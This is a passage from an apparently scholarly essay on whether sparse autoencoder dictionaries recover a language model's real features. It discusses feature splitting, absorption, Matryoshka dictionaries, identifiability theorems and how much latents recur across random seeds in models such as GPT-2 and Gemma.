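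$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

where $x$ is the activation, and training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ until the predictions match the labels as well as possible. The probe doesn't reconstruct activations, and it has no sparsity penalty on latents.

Grindrod describes an error that a probe could expose. An autoencoder might have one latent for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Training penalizes using both for "Lily" more than using one, so the broader latent tends to become active for every woman's name *except* "Lily". Autoencoders trained from new seeds may well have the same gap, since the penalty is the same each time. A probe trained on labeled names doesn't have this penalty. If it classes "Lily" with the other women's names, the exception probably came from the autoencoder.

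Probes have their own faults. The researcher supplies the concept, so a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network has a category with the same boundaries. The probe may also detect a confounding factor instead of the concept. If all the women's names in the labeled set come from novels, the probe may have learned to recognize fiction. And a linear probe looks for a direction, as an autoencoder does, so the two methods aren't completely independent.

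Bogen and Woodward treat a finding as a possible artifact if it appears only in "one very specialized body of data" (footnote 16). A thousand sparse-autoencoder dictionaries are still one kind of data, so removing this suspicion requires a different method rather than more seeds. Using a probe helps, and intervening on the network would help further, because it would be surprising if the sparsity penalty caused the same error in all three methods.

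### Whether there is one correct list

Smith's post was an early expression of doubt that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's real features. Smith thought there was good evidence for a weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some properties as directions. The strong version is that networks represent everything this way. Many researchers also assumed, often without saying so, that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If the strong version and this assumption are both right, a complete catalog of directions would completely describe the network.

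Smith doubts that concepts divide up so neatly. A network might have a unit for dogs, one for greyhounds or one for each, and it isn't clear which concept is simpler. It might also need internal variables that match nothing in the text, such as a counter for how often it has repeated a step. And it might represent something without having any unit for it, which Smith, following Dennett, calls tacit representation. For example, when DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero selects a move after searching many positions, the reason may not be stored explicitly anywhere in the program. This is an objection to the completeness of a list of features, since even the only correct list could leave out what the network represents tacitly.

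Smith's objection to uniqueness uses the example of colored shapes. Suppose a network represents them with six directions, for red, blue, green, circle, triangle and square. An autoencoder with nine latents could learn one for each combination of color and shape, such as "blue square". It would rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent, whereas a dictionary of the six directions would need two, so the sparsity penalty favors the wrong dictionary.

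Peng and colleagues have since proved that this can't happen under certain conditions. They assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of $M$ directions, with at most $K$ of the weights above zero for any input. They also assume that different sparse codes produce clearly different activations, and that every combination of $K$ directions occurs with weights that vary freely. Any other dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly, and whose different sparse codes also produce clearly different activations, needs at least $K$ active latents on some inputs. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it needs at least $2K$ on some inputs. If it has the same $M$ and $K$, it is the same dictionary in a different order.

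The colored shapes don't meet the free-variation condition, because blue and square are always either fully on or fully off, and no shape is both red and blue. If blueness and squareness varied separately in strength, the activations for blue squares would spread over part of a plane. A "blue square" latent covers only a line in that plane, so it could no longer replace the two original directions.

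Real text also breaks the condition because some concepts include others, as "dog" includes "greyhound". For such hierarchies, Peng and colleagues have a weaker theorem. It would determine when each sufficiently common feature is active but only partly determine its direction, the reverse of what happened to the "a" latent at 2,048. The direction can vary because an autoencoder can subtract some of the "dog" direction from the "greyhound" direction and compensate elsewhere without changing the reconstruction.

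The proofs have passed a computer check, so the remaining uncertainty is whether language models satisfy the assumptions. Peng and colleagues say that the uniqueness theorem doesn't prove that such features exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that one might even take it as evidence against the assumptions. The textbook-style survey *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists the conditions for identifiability as an open question. But the theory makes predictions that could fail. Many latents should persist as dictionaries grow, and broad latents that disappear at middle sizes should return at large ones. Smith had said that the strong view predicts this kind of convergence, but knew of no evidence for it at the time, even in toy models.

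Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a different sort of realism. They compare features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers must posit and then discover, and they argue that a network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behavior. They call an explanation faithful if it matches the network's activations layer by layer, not only its final outputs. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't select one dictionary. Two dictionaries that reconstruct a layer's activations equally well are equally faithful to that layer, even if they share no latents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't commit to the view of features behind sparse autoencoders, so their realism could be correct even if every dictionary failed.

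Williams and colleagues reject the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain, without asking which level is correct. If networks are similar, then a large dictionary that divides a broad latent into several narrow ones is an anomaly only to someone who assumes there is a single right answer. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

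This is a good reason not to demand uniqueness, but the biological examples don't show that decompositions are merely useful. Organs and cells are both real, and biologists can be wrong about either. Similarly, the embedding model may represent both "a" and "ab", but it would be a mistake to infer from the 2,048-latent dictionary that the model no longer represents the first letter of "able". *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) makes a similar point in discussing Dennett's idea of real patterns. Beliefs and desires are standard examples of such patterns, although the processes underneath them are notoriously complicated.

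Grindrod objects that latents don't look like basic parts. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four latents of one small autoencoder contribute noticeably to the word "growing". One of them responds to forms of "grow" and contributes the most, leaving little for the others to add. Larger dictionaries contain latents for air conditioning systems and video compression standards. These examples count against the idea that latents are the elements from which word meanings are built. But a network's own units needn't be elements of meaning, and a network trained on the internet may well use one for air conditioning.

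There may also be real structure in the network that is coarser than a single latent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) considers two reasons a latent might fail to reappear in a second dictionary: the direction may be gone, or the second autoencoder may have divided the same region of activation space differently. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues call this basis ambiguity and think it explains much of the instability they found in GPT-2, where many latents reappear individually but others recur only as a shared subspace.

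If a group of latents spans nearly all of activation space, the same subspace will reappear in every run, whatever the network has learned. Its reappearance is informative only if the subspaces from different runs overlap more than random ones of the same dimension would. Even a perfectly reproducible subspace wouldn't show which cases the network groups together, because a subspace doesn't have boundaries as a concept does.

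## Dictionary size and the effects of the sparsity penalty

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent that was active on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary for the same network, three latents replaced it. According to Leask and colleagues, one was active on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ASCII characters. Researchers call this splitting of a latent "feature splitting".

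Someone who had only the small dictionary would report that the network has a category for base64, while someone who had only the large one would report three narrower categories and no general one. The network is the same in both cases, so by Bogen and Woodward's test we should suspect that the borders between categories are artifacts. The dictionaries might differ because the network distinguishes three kinds of base64 and the small dictionary merges them, or because the training objective favors narrow latents whether or not the network also has a general category.

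### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues studied the question with eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 latents to 98,304. All eight had the same training text and the same weight on the sparsity penalty. The squared reconstruction error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14. The average number of active latents per token rose from 35 to 42 over the first two doublings and then stayed between 42 and 44, so the later doublings improved accuracy without noticeably increasing the number of latents used at a time.

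To find out what the extra latents contribute, the researchers use a procedure called stitching, in which they add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measure the error again. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary had missed, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary, and they call it a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they classify a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every direction in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7.

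The dictionary with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the 768-latent dictionary have a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's error is only 0.29 higher. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 have no close match in the smaller dictionary, and adding them to it lowers its error by almost 10%.

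Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller dictionary. The researchers linked latents across the two dictionaries whenever their cosine similarity passed the threshold, then swapped each linked group together. These swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. By alternating additions and swaps, they could turn the 768-latent dictionary step by step into the 12,288-latent one. The method also worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

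This is good evidence that the small dictionaries are incomplete, since it depends on reconstruction error and not on anyone's interpretation of a latent. The result is unlikely to be an accident of training, because 94% of latents had a match in another dictionary of the same size, although the overlap between seeds falls as dictionaries grow. We don't know whether a much larger dictionary would be complete, because the error was still falling at the last doubling, from 1.21 to 1.14.

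### Taking the Einstein latent apart

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger dictionary had combined them. Leask and colleagues investigated this with a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four meta-latents.

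A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A rugby latent decomposed into meta-latents for sports, words starting with R, and Ireland. The meta-latents in a latent for the Android operating system included ones for mobile phones, operating systems, and, less obviously, Californian cities.

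The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latent descriptions matched. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its nearest ordinary counterpart made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

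These decompositions are clearly not arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence against an Einstein feature than they look. The meta-latents leave 45% of the variance unexplained, and the remainder might distinguish Einstein from other German scientists. The matching test would not reveal this, because its four wrong answers described randomly chosen latents, which are much easier to tell apart from an Einstein latent than one for Werner Heisenberg would be.

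The Einstein direction's recognizable parts also have two possible explanations. The autoencoder may have merged several features that the network keeps separate, or the network may have a feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those of related features, which would be useful for predicting similar words after each of them. A meta-SAE would find parts in both cases. The experiment therefore shows that the decoder directions of a large dictionary share parts and so are not atomic, but it doesn't show that those parts are the network's own units.

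Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Templeton and colleagues'. They also acknowledge that their methods don't identify canonical units or the right dictionary size. They advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. When they used single latents to classify text, the size that worked best depended on the dataset.

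### The price of two active latents

Smith's colored shapes show why an autoencoder would merge features: six separate latents need two active at a time, while nine combined ones need only one. To see how much merging saves, suppose that blue and square have perpendicular directions $b$ and $s$ of length 1, and that both are on at strength 1. The activation is

$$b + s \;=\; 1\cdot b + 1\cdot s \;=\; \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\,\frac{b+s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

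Both ways of representing a blue square reconstruct it perfectly. With separate latents for "blue" and "square", the active values add up to 2. A single "blue square" latent points along the sum of the two directions and has a value of about 1.41, which reduces the penalty by 29%. For $n$ perpendicular directions, the penalty falls from $n$ to $\sqrt{n}$. A penalty on the number of active latents would fall by half for the blue square.

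The small dictionary keeps colors and shapes separate only because it has too few latents for the combinations. Ten colors and ten shapes need 20 latents if they are separate and 100 if they are combined. A larger dictionary can combine more features to reduce the sparsity penalty, so it can have a lower loss and yet match the network's features less well.

When one concept includes another, the autoencoder can make a similar saving without any extra latents. Suppose the network has perpendicular directions for "dog" and "labrador". Other dogs activate only the first, and labradors activate both, each at strength 1. With one latent for each direction, a labrador costs 2. Now tilt the labrador latent toward "dog", so that it points along $(t, 1)$, where the first coordinate is the dog direction. The dog latent has to supply only the remaining $1-t$, and the cost of a labrador becomes

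$$(1 - t) + \sqrt{1 + t^2}$$

This is 2 at $t = 0$, about 1.62 at $t = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $t = 1$. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, and nothing changes for other dogs. Training can therefore lower the loss in small steps until the dog latent no longer activates on labradors and represents "dog, but not labrador". Researchers call this feature absorption.

Grindrod's latent for women's names that skips "Lily" is a case of absorption, and it has occurred in practice. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the 300-latent dictionary, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In the 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent skipped Lily and Sue, which had latents of their own.

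The weight of the penalty matters as well as the size of the dictionary. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, of which $k$ are present at once. Each concept's direction consists of a part that the whole family shares and a part of its own with length $\alpha$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, a single shared latent saves $(k-1)\lambda$ compared with $k$ separate ones but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when $\lambda$ is above

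$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For three concepts with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 would favor a separate latent for each fruit, and setting it to 0.45 would favor a single latent for fruit, although the activations are identical. Zhang and colleagues tried 30 synthetic settings, and in all of them the switch came within 15% of the predicted threshold. They also call this "absorption", but here the general latent replaces the specific ones, whereas in the Lily case the specific latent takes over part of the general one's role.

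### Why nested latents do not last

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a more general result. It applies to the ideal version of the method, in which the latents' values minimize the loss exactly and the penalty is the sum of those values. If a dictionary is optimal, no small change to the latents' values can lower the loss, and this limits how the latents can relate to one another. For every latent $d$,

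$$-\left(\cos\theta_{d1}, \dots, \cos\theta_{dm}\right) \in \operatorname{conv}\left\{\tilde f(x) : f_d(x) = 0\right\}, \qquad \tilde f_j(x) = \frac{f_j(x)}{\bar f_j} - 1$$

Here $\theta_{dj}$ is the angle between the decoder directions of latents $d$ and $j$, and $\bar f_j$ is the average value of latent $j$ over all the data. The right-hand side is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the rescaled sparse codes of the inputs on which latent $d$ is off. The condition therefore relates the angles between latents to the values of the other latents when latent $d$ is off.

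For two latents it becomes much simpler:

$$\min_{x:\, f_d(x)=0} \frac{f_j(x)}{\bar f_j} \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta_{dj} \;\le\; \max_{x:\, f_d(x)=0} \frac{f_j(x)}{\bar f_j}$$

Let $d$ be a dog latent and $j$ a labrador latent that is active only when $d$ is. Both ends of the inequality are then zero. This forces $\cos\theta_{dj}$ to be 1, so the two latents point in the same direction and are one latent. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both as separate latents, however different the network's own directions for dogs and labradors are.

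Two unrelated latents, such as one for dogs and one for French, pass this test easily. Suppose the French latent is active at strength 1 on 2% of inputs, so its average value is 0.02. A single French text that doesn't mention dogs then raises the upper limit to 50, well above 2, the largest value $1 - \cos\theta$ can take.

Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition. If the dictionary replaces the dog latent with latents for labradors, poodles and so on, these are mostly active at different times, which makes them stable. If it keeps a dog latent that is inactive on labradors, that latent and the labrador latent are also active at different times. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

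The broad latents of a small dictionary can also differ from the network's features because of what the dictionary leaves out. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent's direction has to include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network. Peng and colleagues saw something like this in their smallest dictionary for gemini-embedding-2, where the latent for words beginning with "a" also contained a little of the directions for "as" and "ab".

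The pressure to split does not go away at any natural dictionary size. If two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent pointing straight at that activation can reconstruct it just as well with a lower sparsity penalty. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, one latent per datapoint is therefore an optimal solution. Fewer are enough if several activations lie along one line from the decoder's bias, and activations within a distance $\lambda$ of the bias need no latent. Adding latents stops helping once the dictionary reconstructs every activation to within $\lambda$.

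Real dictionaries are far from this limit. Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary had 98,304 latents for 300 million tokens of training text. But the result is strong evidence against the idea that enlarging the dictionary is enough to find a network's true features, at least with this penalty. Beyond some size, the dictionary would describe individual pieces of training text instead of the concepts they share.

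### The GPT-2 tests

Dorrell tested the condition on a public dictionary of 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. About 3,700 of them were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, which gives about 14 million ordered pairs. No pair violated the condition on the kind of web text used in training, and neither did any of the larger groups Dorrell tried, which had up to 100 latents. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and there were still no violations.

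This could just mean that the condition is very easy to meet, so Dorrell also applied the autoencoder, without retraining it, to activations for which it was not optimal. On the same text, activations from layer 4 produced 146 violating pairs, layer 6 produced 22, layers 7 and 9 produced none, and layer 10 produced 3. At layer 8, three other collections of mostly English text produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did.

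In English web text, for example, one latent is active on foreign expressions such as "Le Monde Diplomatique", and others are active on ordinary grammatical words. The foreign-word latent is almost always off when the grammar latents are active. In French text, the foreign-word latent is active so often that some grammar latents are never active without it, so they are nested inside it. In Python code, a latent for stray spaces in prose is active on indentation, and a latent for islands and beaches in English is active only within that indentation.

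The failures show that this autoencoder can produce nested latents. It produced none on its training text, which fits Dorrell's explanation that training removes them. We therefore can't infer from their absence that GPT-2 has no nested features.

The tests are weaker than they appear, though. A pair can pass if the narrower latent is active even once while the broader one is off, so only strict nesting counts as a violation. Most of the 24,576 latents were too rare to include even at the lower cutoff, and latents for very specific concepts such as "labrador" would probably be among them. The counts for other layers are not independent, since 18 of the 22 violations at layer 6 involve the same broad latent, which is active near the beginning of each passage. At layer 10 the autoencoder's reconstruction was worse than guessing the average activation, so the three violations there mean little.

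Dorrell also notes that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that the result concerns ideal dictionary learning rather than a particular encoder. The argument for the result therefore relies more on the mathematics than on the GPT-2 results, which are what we would expect if it were true.

### What the penalty explains and what it leaves to the network

Astronomers could dismiss perytons once they knew how a microwave oven produced them. Similarly, we now have a mechanism that would produce several of the puzzling results about dictionary size whether or not the network has the general categories:

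- A general latent disappears in a larger dictionary, because narrow latents that each contain the general direction cost less.
- A general latent skips certain cases, because a more specific latent can rebuild them alone.
- A latent combines independent properties, such as a color and a shape, because one active latent costs less than two.

These results are therefore not evidence for or against the network having a feature for base64, for women's names or for blue.

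The same reasoning applies to some latents that are active very often. In dictionaries for Gemma 2, researchers found pairs of latents with opposite directions, each active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Dorrell shows that an autoencoder whose latents can't be negative needs two of them to describe a single quantity that is away from its lowest value more than half the time. The pairs disappeared when the researchers used a design that allows negative values, so they probably came from the ban on negative values and don't represent two opposed concepts.

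The sparsity penalty explains why the base64 latent should split, but not why it splits into letters, digits and encoded text instead of, for example, odd and even lines. The split lowers the training loss only if the activations for digits differ systematically from those for letters. The "make sure" latent improves the reconstruction, so the activations must vary along something close to its direction. Bussmann and colleagues point out that when a punctuation latent splits, its direction remains as part of the narrower latents for commas and question marks.

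The activations contain information about base64, and about digits within it, and no choice of sparsity penalty could produce that information. But the dictionary provides very little evidence about where the borders between categories lie, including whether digits in base64 form a category of their own while base64 in general doesn't. The differences in the activations might also come from differences in the text that any network would pass on, whether or not it had learned to use them.

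### Whether broad latents come back

Peng and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries do not have to become ever finer. According to what they call the recovery principle, if activations really are sums of a few atomic features, then a dictionary with the right sparsity recovers the most common features first and keeps them as it grows. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features except the $m$ most common. The theorem guarantees that a dictionary of size $m$ approximately recovers feature $i$ if

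$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. As $m$ grows, less is left over, so the guarantee covers rarer features. It is a weak guarantee. If the shares fall off with the square of a feature's rank, then a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about six times as many features. In simulations the dictionaries recovered many more than this.

In real models, dictionaries of different sizes agree fairly well. For the embedding model gemini-embedding-2, 73% of the directions in a dictionary with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. For llama-embed-nemotron-8b, another embedding model, 69% did. Both figures use the common matching threshold of 0.7. Matching latents by when they are active, which gives more information about their borders, lowers the figures to 60% and 66%. The largest Gemini dictionary also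 contains 114,762 pairs in which one latent is nested within another, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

Dorrell's condition rules out strictly nested latents like these, but the two results assume different objectives. Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders, which limit the number of active latents but don't penalize their values. If the limit allows both "dog" and "labrador" to be active, merging them doesn't lower the loss. The theorem also requires different codes to produce clearly different activations, which excludes having a separate latent for each of many similar datapoints. The nested latents are therefore further evidence that the penalty caused their absence elsewhere.

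Peng and colleagues attribute splitting to a shortage of latents. Suppose the network has features for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has one latent for them, it will mostly represent "pet". With two, the latents will represent "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither will cover all pets. With three, each feature can have its own latent. This explanation predicts that a broad latent will disappear as the dictionary grows and later return, as the latent for words beginning with "a" did.

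However, that latent did not disappear when the smaller autoencoders could use as many latents at once as the largest (128 instead of 32 for the four smallest). Its return in the original series may therefore have depended more on the number of active latents than on dictionary size. If so, some of the merging that Leask and colleagues found might also have occurred because their dictionaries had only about 40 latents active at a time.

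Peng and colleagues suspect that the penalty was also too strong in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries. The latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. They think these directions are similar because each contains a shared part for the area, which should have its own latent. They offer some evidence from their own dictionaries, where the median cosine between directions for different word beginnings was 0.144 at 32,768 latents and 0.008 at 131,072. The larger dictionary could again use twice as many latents at once.

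This only partly answers the charge that the borders come from the method. About 70% of directions persist, which is hard to reconcile with the view that latents are arbitrary, and the theory gives a reason to expect this persistence. But the right sparsity depends on how many features the network combines in each activation, which nobody knows. A researcher could keep raising the limit until the familiar categories appeared, but would then be using those categories to choose the setting. The measurements of merged latents also use the largest dictionary's directions as the standard. Both models are embedding models, so the results may not carry over to a language model's residual stream, as the researchers acknowledge.

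### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Apart from a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

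where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents. For Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the sizes in $M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose that a latent for women's names is in the first group and a latent for "Lily" is in the last. If the general latent skipped "Lily", the first four reconstructions would all miss the name, so absorption now has a cost.

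To measure absorption, the researchers trained linear probes on the activations to recognize a word's first letter, then looked for words where the latent for that letter stayed off and a more specific latent fired instead. With 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for an otherwise similar ordinary one. The Matryoshka dictionary used an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the ordinary one. But the Matryoshka dictionary explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

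The comparison is strong evidence that most of these gaps came from the old objective. The network was the same in both cases, and the probes, which are not autoencoders, could still recover the first letter from the activations. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems are "artifacts of myopic training objectives". *C²R* (2026) similarly attributes splitting and absorption to a penalty that treats each input separately, and reports that requiring consistency across inputs reduces both without worsening reconstruction.

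But a new objective has effects of its own. Shi and colleagues call the nesting a hierarchy "prior" that the researcher imposes. If the first group held 500 latents instead of 2,048, a latent would have to be more widely useful to get into it, and nothing in the network determines which number is right. First letters are a favorable test because everyone agrees that "words beginning with L" is a sensible category with no exceptions, whereas there is no such agreement about most of what a language model represents.

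Bussmann and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. The ordinary autoencoder's general latents were inactive whenever a more specific one was active, while the Matryoshka version recovered nearly the right directions. This is a useful calibration, but the Matryoshka version was trained to match the true average number of active features, about 1.23, which researchers wouldn't know for a language model. In models trained on board games, where researchers know some of the relevant properties, Shi and colleagues report that the evaluation did not distinguish Matryoshka dictionaries from others.

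Later work has found further problems with Matryoshka dictionaries. *SAE++* (2026) proves, under a linear simplification, that a mistake in an early latent can count repeatedly, because every larger reconstruction uses that latent again. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits the design with large reductions in splitting, absorption and composition but says that it "does not fully resolve" them. Matryoshka dictionaries are probably better than ordinary ones for finding general concepts, but they still don't provide a way to tell which of their divisions between features come from the network rather than the method.

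Shi and colleagues describe an alternative called adversarial parameter decomposition, which takes apart the network's weights instead of its activations. It looks for simple components that add up to the weights and of which only a few matter for any one input. In a four-layer language model, the number of components in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied from half to four times the original. By contrast, in transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

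A count that doesn't depend on the researcher's choice may reflect the network, but it could also reflect the method's requirement that researchers be able to remove any combination of the components marked unimportant without harming the model. The decomposition didn't fully meet that requirement, since a deliberate search found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. A stable count is also weaker evidence than stable components, because two runs could each find 7,000 components but divide the weights differently.

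## Random seeds and the structure that recurs across them

Researchers can give reasons for choosing a dictionary size or a sparsity penalty, but not for choosing one seed over another. Leask and colleagues found that few latents depended on the seed, but later studies of larger dictionaries with a different design found many that did.

### Two runs, then nine

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the language model Pythia 160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

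To compare two dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent in one dictionary its own partner in the other and maximizes the total cosine similarity of the pairs. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbor wouldn't guarantee separate partners, because two latents may have the same nearest neighbor. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.3 with B2. Both are nearest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.2, but pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.65, so the algorithm chooses the second pairing.

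They ran the algorithm separately on the decoder directions and the encoder weights. A latent counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents passed. The others, which they call orphans, mostly had partners that responded to unrelated text.

With seven more runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents. The overlap shrank when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more latents be active at once, and it grew with longer training.

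Many orphans were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a good description did not guarantee recurrence.

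An interpretable orphan might mean that the second dictionary missed something real. Two dictionaries could each contain a different selection from one long list of features. If so, larger dictionaries should eventually overlap more, because each covers more of the list, but Paulo and Belrose found the opposite at the sizes they tried. The list may be so long, with so many rare features, that these dictionaries were still far too small. They conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a universal list of what the model uses.

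Paulo and Belrose also warn that dictionaries can look alike because they were trained from the same seed. Nikita Balagansky and others had used the public Gemma Scope autoencoders to report good matches between latents in neighboring layers of Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in that collection had started from the same seed. Latents that begin training in the same direction may finish close together even if the layers have little in common, so the matches are probably due in part to the shared seed.

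The order of the training text may have a similar effect. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that runs trained on the same text in the same order are easier to match. They used a fixed order, as Paulo and Belrose did, so these figures may overstate how much would recur if the order changed too.

### How often a latent reappears

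With only two runs, a latent either matches or doesn't. A latent that turns up in half of all runs would count as shared or as an orphan by luck. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent $i$ in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. If the count is $X_i$, the estimated probability that the latent reappears in a new run is

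$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/95}$, or about 0.05 for a latent that appears in half the runs. A latent counts as stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In this setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average probability was about 0.75.

The share of unstable latents varies a good deal. In the same paper, it was 45% in one model and 8% in another at the same layer and dictionary size. It was only 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, but 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M with a dictionary of 65,536. The matching algorithm makes little difference, since one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matches. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then leveled off near 8%.

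Many unstable latents respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, whereas a typical stable latent responds to "no longer" and similar phrases. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurs in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish stable latents from unstable ones 88% of the time.

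To see how much the two groups matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set random selections of latents to zero. An unstable latent is active on about 0.18% of tokens and a stable one on 0.44%, so they removed four times as many unstable latents to make the comparison fairer. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it substantially. When they replaced GPT-2's activations with the damaged reconstructions, its next-token predictions worsened in the same pattern.

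The prediction test is more informative than explained variance, which measures only how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. The test shows that GPT-2 depends on information carried by the stable latents, but not that it uses those latents as units, since removing any large part of an activation would probably hurt its predictions.

Unstable latents can be useful too. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and remained more stable. But some of its latents had drifted toward directions that rarely reappear, so these directions evidently help with reconstruction.

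### Two dictionaries for one plane

Basis ambiguity would explain how a latent can be useful and still fail to reappear in another run. Suppose one run places three latents in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another run places them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every latent is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbors in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5. No pair passes the threshold of 0.7, so all six latents count as orphans.

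Yet either set can rebuild any activation in the plane without negative values. An activation of length 1 at 60 degrees takes a single latent in the second dictionary and two in the first:

$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) = 1\cdot(1, 0) + 1\cdot\left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

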